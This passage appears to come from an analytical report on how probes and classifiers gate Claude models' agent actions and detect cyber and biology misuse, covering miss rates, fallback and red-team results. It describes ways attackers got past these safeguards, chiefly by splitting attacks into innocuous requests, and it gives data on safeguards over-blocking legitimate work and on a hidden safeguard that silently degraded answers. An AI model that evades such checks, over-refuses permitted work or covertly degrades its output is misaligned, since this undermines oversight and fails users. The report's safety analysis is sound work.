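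The fixed rules were part of the problem, because 93 of the actions were file edits that skipped the classifier. But even if all 93 were harmful, the classifier itself missed at least 22 of the 49 other harmful actions (45%). The prompts were deliberately ambiguous, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

Auto mode did much better when the danger was obvious. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. A human reviewer may therefore be a weak final stage if the gate asks for approval too often.

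The classifier seems to do better with more information about what the agent is working on. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, supplied successful synthetic attacks, and Anthropic then gave the classifier facts such as whether a code repository was public. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A probe can use such facts only if they are in the agent's context, whereas a separate classifier can receive them directly.

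### Evidence from production

No company appears to have published production error rates for an activation probe that gates individual tool calls. The probe in Anthropic's auto mode screens tool results, not calls, and Anthropic gives no separate error rates for it.

Anthropic commissioned a test of the whole system from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode's safeguards, or about two of 2,160 attempts if each model faced every attack. With so few successful attacks to prevent, the test could not show how much the probe contributed.

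Anthropic also uses a classifier to gate tool calls during its own cyber evaluations. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the classifier checks for attempts to break out of the test environment and for unexpected internet access. An alarm blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task is reasonable in a test, where a false alarm wastes only an experiment, but it would be much more disruptive for a customer halfway through a long job.

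## How deployed cyber and misuse safeguards use probes

Google and Anthropic both run activation probes on real user traffic to detect misuse by the person giving the instructions, such as an attempt to write ransomware. The resulting decisions mostly apply to whole prompts or conversations, not to an agent's individual actions.

Kramár and colleagues write that their study informed misuse probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. Their statement doesn't specify which design Google chose, where it set the threshold or what happens to a flagged prompt. Their experimental cascade, which passed uncertain prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, may differ from the deployed system. Anthropic has published more detail about Claude's safeguards.

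### From detection to blocking

Anthropic introduced cyber-specific probes with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced the probes after using the model to find more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software, a skill that could also help attackers. Anthropic used the probes to detect misuse by measuring activations while the model wrote its response. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic might later block malicious traffic in real time, and that this would hinder some legitimate research and defensive work.

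In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model much stronger at cyber tasks, but only to vetted organizations (about 200, SC Media reports). According to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber section of the model's system card, Anthropic used probes to monitor three categories of use: prohibited use, high-risk dual use and dual use, where "dual use" means work that can help both attackers and defenders. Because Anthropic had vetted every user, it could rely mainly on restricted access to prevent misuse.

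The release of Claude Fable 5 in June removed that protection by making a model of this class available to everyone. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but adds safeguards that can block a request.

### The two stages

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a cascade for detecting cyber misuse, modelled on the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A probe screens all traffic and escalates anything suspicious to a trained language-model classifier. The classifier then decides whether to block the conversation, based partly on the probe's output.

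Anthropic uses the same arrangement for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, but its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the traffic that the probe flags and escalates as "cyber related" instead of suspicious. This may only be a change of wording. If the wording is literal, the probe detects the subject of the traffic and the classifier judges whether it is harmful. That would suit a linear probe, which often reacts to subject matter anyway, and the first stage would miss fewer attacks. But the classifier would have to review a lot of ordinary security work.

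To train the cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges and altered them to imitate the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then added attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

A probe is closely tied to one model. For a public bug bounty, Anthropic wanted participants to attack safeguards like Fable 5's, but running on Claude Opus 4.8. It kept the same language-model classifier but trained a new probe for Opus 4.8 on the same data.

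Fable 5's other safeguards, which cover biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (training a competing model on Fable's answers), may not use probes. Anthropic describes them only as classifiers. In its launch announcement, Anthropic calls all of Fable 5's new classifiers "separate AI systems". That description fits the second cyber stage but not the first, which reads Fable's own activations.

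Anthropic also uses linear probes for monitoring. To test how often the safeguards for Opus 5 blocked searches for vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled traffic from these probes and had a language model grade it. The sample is likely to leave out the kinds of request that the monitoring probes miss. If the blocking probe misses the same kinds, the test will overstate its performance.

ExploitBench gives an agent up to 300 turns to build a working attack from a known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. In one published result, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. That delay may be acceptable for exploit development, which usually takes many steps, but it would be far too long for a gate on individual actions.

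### What happens after an alarm

The response depends on how the user reaches the model. Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps automatically fall back to Opus 4.8 and notify the user. Some other Claude interfaces also fall back automatically, and the customer can't turn this off.

The Messages API, which developers use to build their own products, blocks the request by default and returns a reason with a category. Developers can write their own fallback or switch on an automatic one. If they do neither, an agent may stop in the middle of a long job.

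How much harm fallback prevents depends on how far the weaker model trails the stronger one. In a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 22, so switching models would eliminate about 90% of the exploits. But on CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce a known vulnerability from a description, Mythos 5 succeeded 83.8% of the time and Opus 4.8 78.1%. Fallback would barely hinder an attacker who only needed to reproduce known vulnerabilities, though a false alarm would also do little damage to a legitimate user doing the same task.

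These figures are for models without external safeguards. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, so it may refuse a request that Fable 5 has passed to it.

Fable 5.1 still falls back to Opus 4.8 on most interfaces, although Opus 5 is newer and more capable. A likely reason is that Opus 5 produced 131 working exploits in the Firefox test, about six times as many as Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is the safer fallback, but legitimate users moved to it lose more capability than they would with Opus 5.

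### Four categories of cyber use

After restoring access to Fable 5, which it had suspended following the launch, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. It has four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, evading antivirus software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
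| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, gaining higher privileges on a system | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, reverse-engineering malware | Allow |

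Anthropic prohibits the first group of techniques because they help attackers far more than defenders. Some defenders use them, but Anthropic considers the potential harm too great.

High-risk dual use is harder to police because security professionals do such work every day. In a penetration test, for example, a company pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. A criminal may take the same steps. Anthropic writes that the difference is who is doing the work and what authorization they have.

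### Why activations can't show who has permission

Suppose a server's owner and an attacker each ask an agent to try to gain administrator access to the server. If they give the agent the same text, the model computes the same activations and the probe produces the same score, so no threshold can separate the two requests.

Asking users to state their authorization doesn't solve this, because an attacker can type the same statement. A probe might detect that the model represents the claim as implausible, but it would miss a convincing lie. An agent can sometimes find further evidence, such as a contract that defines the scope of a test, but an attacker may be able to forge that too.

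The probe may also lack information about what other models can do. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find only those vulnerabilities that other widely available models can also find. The boundary between allowed and disallowed requests therefore moves whenever another company releases a stronger model, even though the request and Fable's activations are the same.

Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been dangerous. The same jailbreak would not help an attacker today, because every vulnerability scanner can detect the flaw. A classifier trained on the old labels would keep flagging the request until Anthropic retrained it or changed its instructions.

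For Opus 5, Anthropic adopted a rule that depends more on what the model can see. The safeguards let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers write, but block the same search in compiled binaries, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the binary. Fable 5.1 follows the same rule.

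A probe or text classifier can learn to recognize source code, but the presence of source code is only a rough guide to intent. Anyone can download an open-source program's code and look for flaws to attack, and a company may have good reasons to check a program it bought without the source code. The classifier also has to distinguish reverse-engineering malware, which is on the benign list, from other work on binaries.

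### Verification as a different threshold

The text doesn't show who has permission, so an operator has to find out some other way. Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, security professionals apply by submitting details of their identity and work, and those who qualify face fewer blocks.

By the cost rule from the section on thresholds, a gate needs a higher likelihood ratio, meaning stronger evidence, to refuse a request when harmful requests are rarer or wrongful refusals cost more. Verification makes harmful requests rarer. It may also make a wrongful refusal more costly, because the user's job depends on the work. Suppose that missing a harmful request for an exploit costs $1,000 whoever sends it, and that the other figures are as follows:

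| | Unverified users | Verified users |
|---|---|---|
| Share of exploit requests that are harmful | 5% | 0.1% |
| Cost of a wrongful refusal | $10 | $50 |
| Likelihood ratio needed to refuse | 0.19 | 50 |

A request with a likelihood ratio of 10 would be worth refusing from an unverified user but allowing from a verified one. For unverified users, the ratio required for refusal is below 1, so the gate should refuse some requests even when their scores point slightly towards legitimate use, which is one way to justify a safety margin.

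Anthropic grants exemptions for particular kinds of work, and may not change a numerical threshold to do so. When it released Opus 5, it offered to remove blocks on activities such as bug bounty hunting and vulnerability research. Enterprise customers could also apply to use the model for penetration testing.

In October 2026, Anthropic replaced the programme's single level of access with three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. The tiers cover Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Anthropic and the US government together review in depth every organization that applies for Specialized Access.

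Fewer blocks also make it easier for a dishonest member to do harm, so Anthropic relies more on checks after the event. By default, the programme requires data retention and human review of automated safety flags. A flag can therefore be useful even if it doesn't stop the work immediately.

A stolen account is another danger because the thief would inherit the member's exemptions, which is probably why Anthropic has strict login rules. Members with Defense Access have until December 15, 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication and stop using API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model. Until then, their keys expire every seven days.

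Verification can establish that a user is a professional penetration tester, but not which servers they have permission to attack. Anthropic limits members to security work on their organization's own code, products and infrastructure, and requires separate approval for work on behalf of customers. A probe can't enforce this rule reliably, because the agent's context may not show who owns the target.

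### What attackers got past the safeguards

Anthropic's main automated test for Fable 5 used a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safety training as the attacker. The attacker had up to 400 turns to make another model complete a short offensive cyber task. Whenever the safeguards blocked it, it could return to an earlier point in the conversation or start again. The attacker succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 as the target, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5, each with its own safeguards on.

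Most of the tasks were simple, and some required only encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would normally mean the safeguards had worked. The results measure the whole system, including the model's own refusals, so they don't show how many attacks the probe caught.

Outside testers have also attacked these safeguards. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unlocks most or all harmful cyber tasks.

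| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then several steps of some agentic attacks |
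| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | A working Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 5 | About 100 hours | One task completed |
| 10a Labs | Opus 5 | About 16 hours | No task completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests | No complete exploit using Fable 5.1 alone |
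| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | More than 6,700 prompts | No output usable as a weapon |

In the launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic says a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Most of that testing targeted Opus 4.8, which had a different probe. Participants also couldn't use the API to automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind, which lets an attacker keep trying new wordings until one gets through.

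The UK AI Security Institute's results are the most relevant to agents. Its testers sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several malicious tool calls in a row, although they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task. A safeguard that eventually stops a long attack may therefore allow some harmful actions first. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model, and it warned against using the time its testers needed to compare Fable 5's safeguards with others. Anthropic expects the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but doesn't claim they are unbreakable.

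Whether an attack counts as a safeguard failure can also depend on what other models can do. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it discussed a report in which the model had found vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic considered this a borderline case because many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. By that standard, letting through a working demonstration of an attack need not be a serious failure if the attacker could have got it from another model.

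Anthropic changed the set of tasks in its automated test before releasing Fable 5.1, so the earlier 5% can't be compared directly with the new results. It reran Fable 5 on the revised test and found the two models about equally hard to attack.

Trajectory Labs found a different weakness when it tested Fable 5.1. It reported 11 possible breaks. One was finding and patching a vulnerability, which Anthropic allows. In the other 10, the testers split an attack into requests that were each defensive or educational, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a small utility. They never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal. The safeguards did block requests that stated the goal.

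Six of those 10 sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers obtained one with help from a less capable model. In three of those, the weaker model assembled the exploit from material Fable 5.1 had written. In the fourth, which used Log4Shell, Fable 5.1 wrote some of the parts in separate conversations and ran the script that combined them, while the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at the target.

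A better probe might not have stopped these attacks, because Anthropic's policy permits each of the requests the attackers made to Fable 5.1. A lower threshold could block more of these requests, but it would also block defenders who ask for the same things. Anthropic tries to find patterns across requests, and keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days partly for this purpose. It could use this data to link several conversations from the same account, but not to see what the attacker does with another company's model.

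## How often deployed safeguards stopped legitimate work

During 2026, Anthropic repeatedly changed how readily Claude's safeguards intervene, and usually announced roughly how each change would affect users. These announcements are the best public record of how much a deployed misuse safeguard disrupts legitimate work. Their figures variously describe sessions, test questions, benchmark tasks or calls to the model. They cover the whole safeguard system, in which a probe is only the first stage of the cyber safeguards, so none of them is an error rate for a probe.

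### Complaints about Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.7 came with an updated classifier for violations of Anthropic's usage policy. In April 2026, users filed more than 30 complaints on GitHub that it blocked harmless requests in Claude Code, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. The blocked work included ordinary software development, structural biology and teaching material for a cybersecurity lab. Claude also refused some prompts in Russian.

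Thirty complaints can't show how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many sessions ran without trouble or how many blocked users didn't complain. But some users reported that Claude ignored their approved exemptions for cyber work when they used the API. A better threshold wouldn't have helped them, because the system failed to recognize who they were.

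### The safety margin on Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, it set the classifiers to block some probably benign requests as a safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Without the margin, the classifiers would block only ambiguous and clearly harmful requests. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Blocking a margin of probably benign requests allows for ordinary classifier errors, since a harmful request that looks somewhat safer than it is may still be blocked. It also limits what weak jailbreaks can do, because a jailbreak that makes requests look only slightly safer unlocks only the probably benign requests in the margin. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. It considers a jailbreak more serious if it unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and most serious if it is universal.

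At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers biology, chemistry and distillation as well as cyber. Biology was the most restricted subject, because Anthropic chose to block almost every biology question until it had a more precise classifier.

The model's own refusals caused very few of the interruptions to legitimate work. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 through the API, without the external classifiers, it refused 0.01% of questions that were sensitive but acceptable to answer. That figure greatly understates how often users were interrupted, because it excludes the classifiers' false positives.

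### What outside testers found at launch

Several organizations triggered the safeguards while trying to measure Fable 5's abilities. The first four rows of the table come from *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, and the last comes from a small test by a developer who publishes as seconds0.

| Test | What was counted | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Tasks | About 8% |
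| Humanity's Last Exam | Questions | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long agent tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity | Questions | Nearly 100% |
| seconds0, eight exam subjects | Questions | 36% |

These rates don't contradict Anthropic's 5%. Benchmarks contain far more hard science than ordinary traffic does, and Anthropic counted sessions, not questions.

Results from Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, show that an average score can hide frequent refusals on a single test. Fable 5 scored 75.14% on the company's overall index when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%. Only refused questions could change from right to wrong, so the safeguards must have blocked at least 37.6% of that test.

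In the smaller test, seconds0 used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions. Fable 5's safeguards blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The difference between biology and virology is only four questions, so it could be chance. But the test suggests the classifier reacted to a question's subject rather than its danger, as Anthropic had said it would for biology.

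On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled by itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted some or all of the work to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the switch to Opus 4.8 doesn't necessarily explain the whole gap.

### The June bypass and its cost

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the Amazon researchers' vulnerability-finding report mentioned in the previous section. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

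Anthropic considered the bypass minor but trained a new classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases. The figure, which Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, applies only to that technique. It doesn't measure the share of all cyber misuse that the safeguards catch, or how they would perform against an attacker who changed the technique.

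As a tradeoff, the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic announced the increase but not its size, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many legitimate requests the classifier blocked for each additional attack it stopped.

Some increase in false positives was probably unavoidable. Anthropic said the technique had elicited only routine defensive work. A classifier trained to treat such exchanges as violations is likely to flag similar ones, including ordinary debugging.

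A missed attack can also disrupt work for legitimate users, who in this case lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Even if every fallback were as bad as having no access, a safeguard that triggered in 5% of sessions would take 380 days to disrupt as much work. This supports a cautious setting only if a wider margin would have prevented the order, which isn't clear because Fable 5's margin was already unusually wide.

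### The retuning from July to September

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24 with cyber classifiers that it expected, based on its own testing, to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's (*Introducing Claude Opus 5*). Part of the reduction comes from a new rule that allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Opus 5 could therefore correctly allow a request that Fable 5 would have correctly blocked, even if the classifier judged it the same way.

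Anthropic also sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the sessions that were entirely defensive. Opus 5's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did. This is better evidence of fewer false alarms than a fall in total interventions, because both sets of safeguards were tested on the same sessions and the language model had judged those sessions harmless. However, the language model can make mistakes, and people who do security work on Fable 5 may ask for different things.

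When Anthropic released Opus 5, it began using that model instead of Opus 4.8 to answer biology requests blocked on Fable 5. This didn't make the safeguards trigger less often, but each false alarm disrupted legitimate work less because Opus 5 was more capable.

The second step came on August 7. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate blocked from allowed content. Anthropic added detailed exceptions for benign uses, sought comments from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data generated from the revised rules. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users could ask about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork with far fewer interruptions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still led to a fallback, so Fable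 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

An 85% fall in biology fallbacks reduces total fallbacks by a smaller percentage, which depends on biology's share of the total. If biology accounted for half of a product's fallbacks, the total would drop by about 43%. If it accounted for a tenth, as it might in a coding tool, the total would drop by less than 9%.

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, and that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions. Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, says the 60% figure is for Claude Code and compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5's previous safeguards. The 85% is probably the August improvement announced again, because a further cut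 of the same size would leave only about 2% of the original biology interventions.

Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the newer model, which is better at cyber tasks. For every 100 cyber interventions on Fable 5, the announced reductions would leave about 40 on Fable 5.1 and 15 on Opus 5. This comparison is rough because the two reductions may not use the same unit or the same version of Fable 5's safeguards.

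No intervention rate appears to be public for Claude Fable 5.2, the next version.

### Sessions, calls and trials

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions for any reason. Some users also complained that the model blocked their first message. The headline of The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* combines these two facts, but Anthropic did not say how often the safeguards blocked a greeting.

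In a session-level rate, each affected session counts once, whether the safeguards intervene in one exchange or a hundred. The number of interventions per session is a separate measure. If it falls from ten to four in a coding session, that is a 60% drop, but the user still can't finish without an interruption.

Frontier-Bench provides both kinds of figure for the same work. It contains 74 difficult tasks in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proofs, which an agent carries out through a command line. Anthropic ran each task five times, for 370 trials per model, and sent flagged calls to Opus 4.8:

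| | Calls flagged | Trials with a flag | Approximate number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 42% | 26% | 96 |
| Opus 5 | 5% | 4% | 15 |

Each call to the model is one turn of the agent's loop, so these figures are the closest public ones to a per-action flag rate for Claude's misuse safeguards. They cover all the classifiers, including those for biology, and each flag applies to a whole exchange rather than a single command.

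The flags were concentrated in a minority of trials. If each of Opus 5's calls had independently had a 5% chance of being flagged, a trial with 20 calls would have had a 64% chance of at least one flag, but only 4% of trials had any. For Fable 5, an independent 42% chance per call would have produced a flag in almost every trial of that length, but 74% of trials had none.

The flags were too concentrated for all trials to have been the same length. The flagged Fable 5 trials made up 26% of the total but must have contained at least 42% of the calls, so they averaged at least twice as many calls as the other trials. Tasks that raise suspicion may take more steps, or Opus 4.8 may need more steps than Fable 5 would. One flag may also lead to others, because every later call includes the earlier transcript and can trigger the classifier again.

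The safeguards therefore made no difference on most tasks, but on a few, a fallback model did much of the work instead of the model the customer was paying for. The fallbacks probably also lowered Fable 5's benchmark score, which averaged 33.7% with them included, compared with 18.7% for Opus 4.8 alone.

Almost all of these flags were presumably false alarms, since the benchmark consists of legitimate scientific and engineering work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, completed the same test without triggering its safety classifiers. Opus 5's rate of 4% of trials is a large improvement on 26%, but still 80 times the hypothetical company's limit of 0.05% of tasks. That limit applies to work stopped outright, however, whereas here another model took over.

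Anthropic estimated that a safeguard it applied to AI development would affect an even smaller group. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the estimate as about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Within those organizations, the affected share of traffic would be far higher than 0.03%. It would be about 30% if they produced 0.1% of all traffic, and about 3% if they were heavy users who produced 1%.

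### When an intervention is an error

Like any flag rate, an intervention rate counts both correctly stopped attacks and blocked legitimate requests. Anthropic meant to block some of those legitimate requests but not others.

Under its four-category cyber policy for Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk dual-use requests. The classifier may therefore have been trained to block a harmless scan of a public system, whereas blocking a debugging request is probably a mistake, though both blocks stop legitimate work.

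Anthropic has used the term "false positive" in two senses. Its explanation of the safety margin uses it for any benign prompt the classifiers block. The system card for Fable 5.1 uses it only for blocked uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Under the second definition, a company could reduce its false positives by widening what the classifier is meant to block, even if it still blocked the same requests.

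A relative reduction in interventions also doesn't measure missed attacks. For example, switching the safeguards off would reduce interventions by 100%. Readers need to know how many legitimate requests the safeguards block and how many harmful ones they miss, both before and after retuning.

### The arguments over erring wide

Anthropic's main argument for a wide margin is that waiting for a precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. It estimates the delay at weeks or months. With the broad classifier, most users got the new model immediately, and biology users got the older one for some questions. Falling back to the older model makes this argument much stronger, because refusals would have left those questions unanswered.

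The other argument is that if a missed request could be catastrophic, the threshold rule justifies blocking many requests that are almost certainly harmless. Anthropic judges that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they couldn't find elsewhere, and that an attacker can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Beneficial research can also look alarming. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

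That reasoning applies less easily to reading about security. *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi* (Bai, 2026) reports how security researchers reacted in the days after the launch. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force team complained that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely connected with cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another experienced researcher, thought the safeguards were reacting to keywords. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, also found them a little too sensitive.

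Suiche's explanation is plausible, because earlier tests of both probes and text classifiers found that alarming vocabulary in harmless prompts could trigger them. But a classifier that interpreted every request correctly would also block a lot of security work if its developer set a wide enough safety margin. Users can't tell which of these causes is responsible. Anthropic could fix errors caused by vocabulary with better training data, but would have to accept more risk to narrow the margin.

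The researchers' complaint is serious because a wide margin on cyber requests mainly affects defenders, who use security vocabulary all day and, unlike attackers, have no reason to disguise it. Some legitimate users will also switch to other models. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

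Anthropic also tried to reduce false alarms by hiding a safeguard. At launch, if Fable 5's safeguards detected an attempt to develop a competing frontier model, they would make its answers less useful without telling the user. According to a statement quoted by Willison, attackers can test a visible safeguard to find its boundary, so making it robust takes time, while an invisible one can have a narrower target and very few false positives.

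This has some logic, since an attacker who doesn't know about a block can't search for a way around it. But users who are wrongly affected don't know about it either, so they may blame their own work for the poor answers and can't report the error. Strong complaints led Anthropic to drop the idea the day after the launch, call it the wrong tradeoff and switch to a visible fallback. A hidden intervention would be a particular problem for an agent's operator, because one degraded answer early in a task could spoil the rest of it.

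### Moving the threshold or improving the classifier

An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, training a classifier that better separates harmful requests from legitimate ones, or allowing requests it used to forbid. Only the better classifier reduces false alarms without letting through requests the operator previously wanted to block.

Suppose the scores of legitimate and harmful requests each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the average harmful request scores three standard deviations above the average legitimate one. A threshold that flags 10% of legitimate requests catches about 96% of harmful ones. To cut false alarms by 85%, the operator could raise the threshold until it flags only 1.5% of legitimate requests, but the classifier would then catch only about 80% of harmful ones. To catch 96% while still flagging only 1.5%, the operator would need a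 classifier that separates the averages by 3.9 standard deviations. The 85% cut in false alarms would then correspond to a rise in AUROC of only 0.014, from 0.983 to 0.997.

Anthropic hasn't published curves like these for its safeguards, so the kind of change has to be inferred from its descriptions and from what it reports about missed harm:

| Change | What Anthropic altered | Published evidence on missed harm |
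|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | New classifiers with a wider margin | No progress on cyber tests without evasion |
| Fable 5, July | Retrained cyber classifier | One known technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
| Opus 5, July | Source-code searches allowed, fewer flags on defensive work | Nearly the same coverage of harmful requests as Fable 5 |
| Fable 5 biology, August | Rewritten rules and a retrained classifier | Still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, no figure |
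| Fable 5.1, September | Source-code searches allowed, updated safeguards | Top score on a set of harmful requests, and about as robust as Fable 5 |

Retraining a classifier doesn't automatically reduce both missed attacks and false positives. The new classifier in the July change to Fable 5 was better at stopping the Amazon technique, but it interfered with legitimate programming more often.

Opus 5 shows the effects of all three kinds of change. The source-code rule removed some blocks by redefining what was allowed. The fall in blocked defensive work suggests either a more accurate classifier or a narrower margin. Opus 5's coverage of harmful requests was slightly lower than Fable 5's, and it blocked slightly fewer searches for vulnerabilities in compiled binaries, so Anthropic probably gave up a little detection too. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi considers this a great trade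 for anyone who can accept 99% coverage instead of 100%, and asks why Anthropic didn't apply it to Fable.

Anthropic partly applied it to Fable 5.1 but kept a wider margin. As a result, Fable 5.1 blocked much less than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5 in Anthropic's test of defensive coding.

The evidence that Fable 5.1 catches as much harm as before is encouraging but limited, because a fixed set of harmful requests is too easy to reveal a small loss of accuracy when a classifier gets the top score on it. Tests with an active attacker are more informative. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on only two, both dual-use. In 24 other scenarios, each with a known vulnerability in a single file of code, the attacker never obtained a working exploit, but it did get Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities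 and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, which the policy now allows.
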